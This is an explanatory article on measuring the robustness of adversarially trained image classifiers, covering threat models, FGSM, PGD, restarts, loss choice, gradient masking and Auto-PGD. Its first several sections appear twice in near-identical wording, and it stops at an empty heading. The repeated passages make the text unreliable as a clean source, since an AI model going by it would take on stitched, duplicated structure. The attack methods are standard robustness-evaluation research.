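# Testing adversarially trained networks with PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks: attack strength, training and reporting

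## What adversarial accuracy measures

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture can make the network misclassify it even when a person would notice no difference. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is called an attack. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains the network on pictures that an attack has altered, paired with their correct labels. To measure how well the defence worked, a tester attacks the trained network and counts the test images it still classifies correctly. Two common attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps towards an error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit, and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change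 that causes an error.

Unlike ordinary test accuracy, adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. A weak attack leaves more images correctly classified, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

### The network and its gradient

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for this work, holds small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so to the network it is a list x of 3,072 numbers. The network turns that list into ten scores, the logits, one for each class, and the class with the largest logit is its prediction. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

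pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class y. In this example, L is 0.17 if the first class is the true one and 2.17 if the second is.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights θ and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same method, backpropagation, to compute the gradient with respect to the picture. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. PGD and C&W both follow gradients of this kind.

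### What the attacker may do

A test needs a threat model that limits the attacker, because an unrestricted attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to cause any wrong answer, though a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class. Tests usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the whole network, including its weights. This assumption is deliberately harsh on the defence, because a network that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who has less information, though the converse does not hold.

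The threat model limits the attacker's capability with a norm and a perturbation budget ε. The norm measures the size of a change δ to the picture, and ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. All the pictures within ε of the original form the ε ball around it.

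The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and testers commonly divide by 255 to bring the values between 0 and 1. Under this budget, an attack may change a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may change all 3,072 values at once. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same budget. The figure is meaningful only with its norm, because a change that uses the full 8/255 at every position has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that testers commonly set for CIFAR-10.

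A budget such as 8/255 has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same throughout the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended networks, took its thresholds from the earlier literature for this reason. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

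Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not stay within an ℓp ball. They defend testing within one because a network that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, which makes passing a minimum requirement.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The true adversarial accuracy of a network, for a given norm and ε, is the share of test images that no allowed change can make it misclassify. For n images and a classifier f:

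(1/n) Σ 1[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The allowed changes include leaving the image unaltered, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

There are too many permitted pictures to check every one. At 8/255, each stored value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a photograph with 3,072 values can have about 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is, in general, NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method), even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

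Testers use an attack to search for adversarial examples. If the attack succeeds, it produces an altered image that anyone can check by feeding it to the network, and the network is marked wrong on the original image. If the attack fails, either the perturbation ball contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one, and the tester has to count both cases as correct answers. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy for the same images.

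Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack is biased downwards. They call the gap between the true and the measured risk the network's obscurity to that attack. A larger test set does not close this gap. Certified methods give a lower bound on true adversarial accuracy, often a very loose one, by proving for some images that no allowed change can cause a misclassification.

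Papers seldom use different terms for the two quantities. In a results table, "adversarial accuracy" (or "robust accuracy") nearly always means the measured figure, which is incomplete without the name of the attack.

### Training and attacking as one problem

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training and attack into a single objective:

min over θ of E₍x, y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

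S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that make even that worst loss low. If the true inner maximum for an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no adversarial example exists for that image.

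Each training step runs an attack on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered batch. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this update when the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, which is empirical evidence for the procedure but not a proof. In training, as in testing, an attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. Training against a weak attack can yield a network that resists that attack and little else.

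The simplest attempt at the inner problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Close to x, the loss is approximately a flat slope:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

On a flat slope the best plan under an ℓ∞ budget is obvious. Each value should move by the full ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. That gives

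x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Each value moves by at most ε, but the effect adds up over thousands of values. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason adversarial examples exist. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

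A deep network's loss is not a linear function of its input. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes a single step over which that gradient may no longer hold, whereas PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry and colleagues tested both attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. The first two adversarial figures therefore overstate the network's robustness, and the third may too.

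Those numbers are from 2017, and training has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean adversarial accuracy of 53.44% and a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% over 98 networks on the leaderboard for the same dataset and budget. The adversarial accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is considerably stronger than FGSM, but it is still an upper bound.

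More attack steps do not help against a network with gradient masking, which means that its gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* describes gradient masking as the local gradient failing to align usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

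## What adversarial accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make the network misclassify it, even when a person would notice no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding such pictures is called an attack. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains the network on pictures that an attack has already altered, together with their correct labels. To measure how well the defence worked, a tester attacks the trained network and counts the test images it still classifies correctly. Two common attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps towards an error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit, and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which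 searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

Unlike ordinary test accuracy, adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. A weak attack leaves more images correctly classified, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

### The network and its gradient

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for this work, holds small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list x of 3,072 numbers. The network turns that list into ten scores, the logits, one for each class, and the class with the largest logit is its prediction. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

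pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class y, so it is about 0.17 if y is the first class and 2.17 if it is the second.

Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights θ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the picture instead. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. PGD and C&W both follow gradients of this kind.

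### What the attacker may do

A useful test of a network needs a threat model, because an attacker allowed to do anything could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually any wrong answer, though a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class. Tests usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the whole network, including its weights. This assumption is deliberately harsh on the defence, because a network that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one with less information, but the converse does not hold.

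A norm and a perturbation budget define the attacker's capability. The norm measures the size of a change δ to the picture. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the threat model allows. All the pictures within ε of the original form the ε ball around it.

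The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and testers commonly divide by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. Under this budget, a stored value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in an image may change at once. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same budget. ε can only be interpreted together with its norm. A change that uses the full 8/255 at every position has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that testers often set for the same images.

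The budget, here 8/255, has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended networks, takes its thresholds from earlier literature for this reason. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

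Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not stay within an ℓp ball. They defend the convention of testing within one because a network that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, which makes passing a minimum requirement.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The true adversarial accuracy of a network, for a given norm and ε, is the share of test images that no allowed change can make it misclassify. For n images and a classifier f:

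(1/n) Σ 1[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The allowed changes include leaving the image as it is, so adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

Checking every permitted version of a photograph is impractical. At 8/255, each stored value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a photograph with 3,072 values has up to about 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. Random sampling does not help much either, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just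 under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

Testers use an attack to search for adversarial examples. If the attack succeeds, it produces an altered image that anyone can check by feeding it to the network, so the original image permanently counts as an error. If it fails, the ball may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one, and the tester has to count both cases as correct answers. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy for the same images.

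In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) observe that an ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack underestimates the true adversarial risk. They call the gap between the true and the measured risk the network's obscurity to that attack. A larger test set does not close this gap. Certified methods prove for some images that no allowed change can succeed, which gives a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, though often a very loose one.

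Papers seldom use separate terms for the two quantities. In a results table, "adversarial accuracy" (or "robust accuracy") nearly always means the measured figure, which is incomplete without the name of the attack.

### Training and attacking as one problem

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training and attack into a single objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep this worst loss low. If the true inner maximum for an image is below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no adversarial example exists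 for that image.

Each training step runs an attack on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images as though they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that the procedure works. In training, as in testing, the loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum, so training against a weak attack can produce a network that resists that attack and little else.

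The simplest attempt at the inner problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Close to x, the loss behaves approximately like a flat slope:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

On a flat slope the best plan under an ℓ∞ budget is obvious. Each value should move by the full ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. That gives

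x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. No value moves by more than ε, but the effect adds up over thousands of values. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason networks are vulnerable. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM is exact. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

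FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and takes a single step. Because the loss is nonlinear, that gradient may no longer hold over the full distance. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with both attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. The lowest figure is the best estimate of the network's adversarial accuracy, though the true value may be lower still.

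Those numbers are from 2017, and training has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean adversarial accuracy of 53.44% and a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% over 98 leaderboard networks for the same dataset and budget. The adversarial figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is a much harder test than FGSM, but it is still an average of upper bounds.

Gradient masking is a property of a network that makes its gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist, so extra attack steps don't help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as the local gradient failing to line up usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. A change as simple as multiplying every logit by 100 can cause it. Each picture keeps its predicted class, so the set of adversarial examples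 doesn't change. But logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100, and in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, the largest probability rounds to 1 and the others to 0. If the most probable class is the true one, the loss and its gradient are then zero, and FGSM returns the original picture.

### How a weak attack reverses a ranking

There is no reason to expect an attack to miss about as much on one network as on another, so an upper bound may not be good enough for comparing them. In an invented example, two networks are tested on 100 images, and the true values are known.

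| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly before any attack | 90 | 86 |
| Of these, images with an adversarial example within ε | 60 | 36 |
| True adversarial accuracy | 30% | 50% |
| Images on which the weak attack finds an adversarial example | 25 | 30 |
| Adversarial accuracy under the weak attack | 65% | 56% |

Under the weak attack, A's measured accuracy is 9 points higher than B's, but its true adversarial accuracy is 20 points lower. The attack misses 35 of A's vulnerable images and only 6 of B's, perhaps because A masks its gradients. A better attack that succeeded on 55 images for A and 34 for B would give accuracies of 35% and 52%. Both figures would still be too high, but they would correctly rank B above A.

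Something similar happened to PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean each picture before the network classifies it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Uesato and colleagues list its accuracy as 75% under its original evaluation, compared with 47% for adversarial training. Their stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but barely lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are much smaller now, but a further attack can still reverse the ranking. MeanSparse is an operator that its designers added to an already trained network, the one in first place on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scores 75.28% and the original 73.71%, so Bunzel calls the MeanSparse version the most robust. The leaderboard also records a further attack that replaces misleading gradients with an approximation,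 and this lowers the MeanSparse score to 73.10%, below the original's 73.71%. Both of these figures are upper bounds, so they cannot prove which network is more robust. Proving that would require a certified lower bound for one network above the other's upper bound.

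## Running projected gradient descent as a test

PGD repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size. When a step carries the picture outside the allowed region, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed picture. The whole attack fits on one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves an image back into the allowed region if it falls outside. PGD-k takes k steps, so it needs k gradients per image.

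Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection treats each colour value separately and moves any value more than ε from its original back to the nearer limit. The attack then clips each value to the range an image file can hold, 0 to 255 on the stored scale. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, follows this order in a study of PGD on a small clothing classifier, though under ℓ∞ the reverse order gives the same result. Without clipping, the attack can use images with values outside the valid range. The measured accuracy may then fall below the true robust accuracy, so it is no longer an upper bound.

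An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking the sign, and it projects by scaling the whole change δ down to length ε whenever δ is longer than that. Clipping afterward only moves values closer to their originals, so it cannot make δ longer than ε.

The table shows one colour value over seven steps of an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The original value is 120, so it must stay between 112 and 128, and a random start has moved it to 123. The slopes are invented.

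| Step | Value before | Slope of the loss | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | positive | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | positive | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | 127 | positive | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | positive | 130 | 128 |
| 5 | 128 | negative | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | 126 | positive | 128 | 128 |
| 7 | 128 | negative | 126 | 126 |

At steps 3 and 4 the slope is still positive, but the projection holds the value at 128. At step 5 the slope has changed sign even though the value is still 128, because the slope depends on the whole picture and the other 3,071 values have been changing. Clipping has no effect in this example. It would for an original value of 250, where the budget allows 242 to 258 and clipping reduces this to 242 to 255.

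Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. Each step moves every input value with a non-zero gradient by exactly α, whatever the gradient's size, so a tester can calculate before the run how far the attack can move the input.

### Steps, step size and reach

PGD can change a pixel value by at most kα in k steps of size α. Each limit of the allowed range is ε from the original value, but a random start may put the value at one limit, 2ε from the other. If kα is less than 2ε, the attack therefore can't reach part of the ball from some random starts.

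Mądry and colleagues used an attack with 7 steps of 2 and ε = 8 to train on CIFAR-10, and again as their shorter test. The steps can move a pixel value by at most 14, while its allowed range is 16 wide. With a uniformly random start, about one value in four begins too close to one limit to reach the other. For MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. These steps cover 0.4, so two values in three would be unable to reach one of their limits if every range were the full 0.6 wide. Fewer are affected in practice because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A black pixel can only get lighter, so its range is 0.3 wide and 40 steps are enough to cross it.

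The longer runs by Mądry and colleagues pass the check easily, with 20 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST. Those runs also produced lower accuracies, but their greater reach may not be the reason. A longer run also computes more gradients, so it can correct its direction more often, and Mądry and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), a study of classifiers for security data, ran PGD for 10 steps of 0.01 at budgets up to ε = 0.30. Such a run can move a value by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM uses the full budget in a single step. On a set of network-traffic records, the classifier's accuracy averaged over the budgets was 0.761 under PGD and 0.713 under FGSM, so PGD was the weaker attack.

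Rajhans and Khawarev then kept the 10 steps and varied their size. Average accuracy was 0.776 with steps of 0.005, 0.724 with 0.02, 0.679 with 0.05 and 0.674 with 0.10. PGD became stronger than FGSM at 0.05, the smallest size they tried at which ten steps can cover the full 0.30. They attribute PGD's weaker results with smaller steps to the normalisation of their tabular data, but the step size would limit the total distance in the same way for photographs. They also treat 10 × 0.01 as if it were 0.30. The step size they propose, α = ε/k, leaves rather little margin, because k steps reach the limit from the original input only if the gradient never changes sign, and they cover only half the distance across the ball.

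A step size of α = ε/4, or 2 when ε = 8, leaves more margin. Durgule's 20 steps of that size can cover a distance of 5ε, which is 2.5 times the width of the ball.

Beyond that, the benefit of extra steps falls off quickly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked twelve defended networks from RobustBench with steps of ε/4. Among the images PGD fooled, the median number of steps was two or three on every network, and the mean ranged from about 3 to 8. A few images took hundreds of steps. On the seven networks with both figures reported, going from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more between 7 steps and 20, from 50.0% to 45.8% on the main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and from 47.1% to 43.7% on a narrower network trained the same way.

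### Random starts and restarts

With a random start, the attack takes its first step from a point drawn uniformly from the ball around the original picture, usually by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value. This moves the attack away from the original picture, where the gradient may be unusually uninformative.

A random start can strengthen or weaken a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues compared plain FGSM with a version that makes a small random move first. The random move strengthened the attack on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1%, but weakened it on the adversarially trained network, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%. A single step probably cannot make up for a poor starting point, whereas many steps can.

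Randomness helps mainly because a second run can end somewhere else. To combine runs, the tester counts an image as an error if any run fooled the network on it. Suppose a network classifies ten unaltered images correctly, one run fools it on images 1 to 4, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each run alone gives an accuracy of 60%, so the average and the lowest accuracy are also 60%. The correct figure is 40%, because adversarial examples exist for six of the ten images.

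Mądry and colleagues varied both steps and starts on their adversarially trained MNIST network, whose accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 with 100. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered it by 1.4 points with one start and by 1.1 with 20. The extra starts lowered accuracy more here, but they also multiplied the computation by 20, while the extra steps multiplied it by only 2.5. The network's error rate rose from 6.8% with one start and 40 steps to 10.7% with 20 starts and 100 steps, an increase of more than half.

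Their CIFAR-10 table has no rows with restarts, but later results on another CIFAR-10 network suggest that restarts may matter less on this dataset. Doldo and colleagues tested a network that Carmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Its accuracy was 62.02% under a single 500-step run from the unaltered image, and 61.92% when they split the 500 steps among several starts.

### Which picture counts, and which loss

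With a fixed step size, the loss can fall as well as rise between steps, so a network may misclassify the picture after step 12 and classify it correctly again after step 20. Projection and clipping keep the picture inside the ball at every step, so any picture the network misclassifies is a valid adversarial example. A tester should therefore check the prediction after each step and stop at the first error. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) do not make this check and always run to the end. This wastes computation, and a tester who evaluates only the final picture may miss some successful attacks.

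Keeping the picture with the highest loss is a common alternative, but it can fail when there are more than two classes. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 for one picture and gives two other classes 0.30 each. It classifies this picture correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. For another picture, it gives the true class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50. The network misclassifies this picture, but the loss is only 0.80. A tester who saved only the higher-loss picture would record the attack as failed.

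The example also shows that cross-entropy is a stand-in for the attacker's actual goal, a change of class. It usually works well enough, but it fails on networks whose logits are large enough to mask the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy was 78.94%, and changing the step size or adding momentum (carrying part of the previous move into the next one) made no difference. With the CW loss, which compares the true class's logit with the largest other logit, the same fixed-step attacks reduced accuracy to between 40% and 43%.

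The network was the same, so nearly half its apparent robustness came from the choice of loss. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate, because it restored the gradient.

Cross-entropy is sometimes the stronger choice. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 44.83% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy and 45.82% with the CW loss, both with steps of ε/4. Running both and keeping the worst result for each image is safer than guessing which will do better.

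### Does PGD find the worst case?

PGD climbs towards a local maximum of the loss, a point from which every small move makes the loss fall. A much higher maximum could exist elsewhere in the ball. To look for one, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and ran each one until the loss levelled off. For a given image and network, the final losses were all within a narrow range, with no outliers. Separate plots of 20 runs per image show the loss rising steeply, then flattening after a few steps.

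The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as two random points in the ball. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate maxima of similar height, so it matters little which one a run reaches.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network robust to PGD would be robust to all first-order attacks, including those nobody has written yet. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

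The evidence is good but covers only ten images, and similar losses do not guarantee the same prediction. If the final losses for an image fall on both sides of the point where the network changes its answer, some starts will succeed and others will fail. This would explain how 20 starts could raise the error rate on MNIST by 2.8 points even though the losses cluster.

The network of Atzmon and colleagues is a harder case for the conjecture because PGD on the CW loss, which is also a first-order attack, succeeded on about half of the images that had survived PGD on cross-entropy. To hold for networks like that one, the conjecture needs at least the condition that the loss has a usable gradient. Mądry and colleagues had based the conjecture on networks where PGD visibly raised the loss.

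A loss curve that levels off is a useful sign that more steps would add little to that run, but it doesn't measure robustness. Durgule recorded the loss at every step for networks trained at two budgets. The networks had similar average loss curves but substantially different adversarial accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. Durgule tested one small architecture on one dataset, so the finding may not hold for larger networks.

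### Letting the attack choose its step size

Croce and Hein object to the fixed step size for three reasons. First, it does not guarantee convergence even on simple convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the size chosen. Second, it does not account for the number of steps available. The loss flattens early whether the run has 50 steps left or 900, so a large number of steps is poor evidence of a strong attack. Third, the attack continues in the same way whether the loss is rising or has stalled.

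Their comparison of step sizes supports the first objection. The table gives adversarial accuracy at ε = 8/255 for four CIFAR-10 networks, including three 2019 defences by Carmon and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Mustafa and colleagues. Each attack used cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five starts, and the fixed-step runs had no momentum.

| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
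|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

All of these settings pass the reach check, since even 100 steps of ε/10 can travel 10ε. On the first two networks, ε/10 and ε/4 perform about the same, and 2ε is a little worse. On the other two, steps of 2ε work far better than the smaller ones. A step that large can move a value from one side of the ball to the other. Croce and Hein suspect that such networks have a loss surface unsuited to ordinary gradient climbing, so that the large step works as a kind of informed random search. A tester who tried only ε/10 would report 17% robust accuracy for a network whose robust accuracy is below 5%.

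Auto-PGD, the method in the last column, begins with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls. It reviews the step at checkpoints that come closer together as the run goes on. For a run of 100 steps they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87 and 93, with a last one at 99 that comes too late to matter. At each checkpoint Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss;
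- the step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, at least 15 of the 19 steps between steps 22 and 41 must raise the loss, or the first condition halves the step size. After each halving, the attack continues from the picture with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 and can shrink to 0.125 by the end. The long opening phase searches widely, and the later phases refine the best region found.

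Auto-PGD also uses momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. Croce and Hein fixed all these constants in advance, so the user chooses only the number of steps. The method is still in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the same halving scheme and starting step.

Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100. They compared it with Auto-PGD runs of 25 to 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Mądry and colleagues. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss in every case. This counts somewhat against the strongest reading of the first-order conjecture, because another first-order attack found better maxima on the networks that had inspired the conjecture. The difference in accuracy was small, though. The CIFAR-10 network's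 accuracy was 44.56% under Auto-PGD and 44.81% under the best fixed-step version, and the MNIST network's was 89.40% and 90.29%.

Croce and Hein then compared the two methods on 43 networks, running fixed-step PGD in six versions (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the CW loss. The average margin was modest. Under cross-entropy, the version that was most often the strongest of the six, momentum with steps of ε/4, left an average accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD lost mostly on networks like those of Zhang and Wang, where the extreme step of 2ε works best. Its main benefit is therefore protection against a bad choice of step size, and it improves much less on a well-chosen one.

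### Cycling and early stopping

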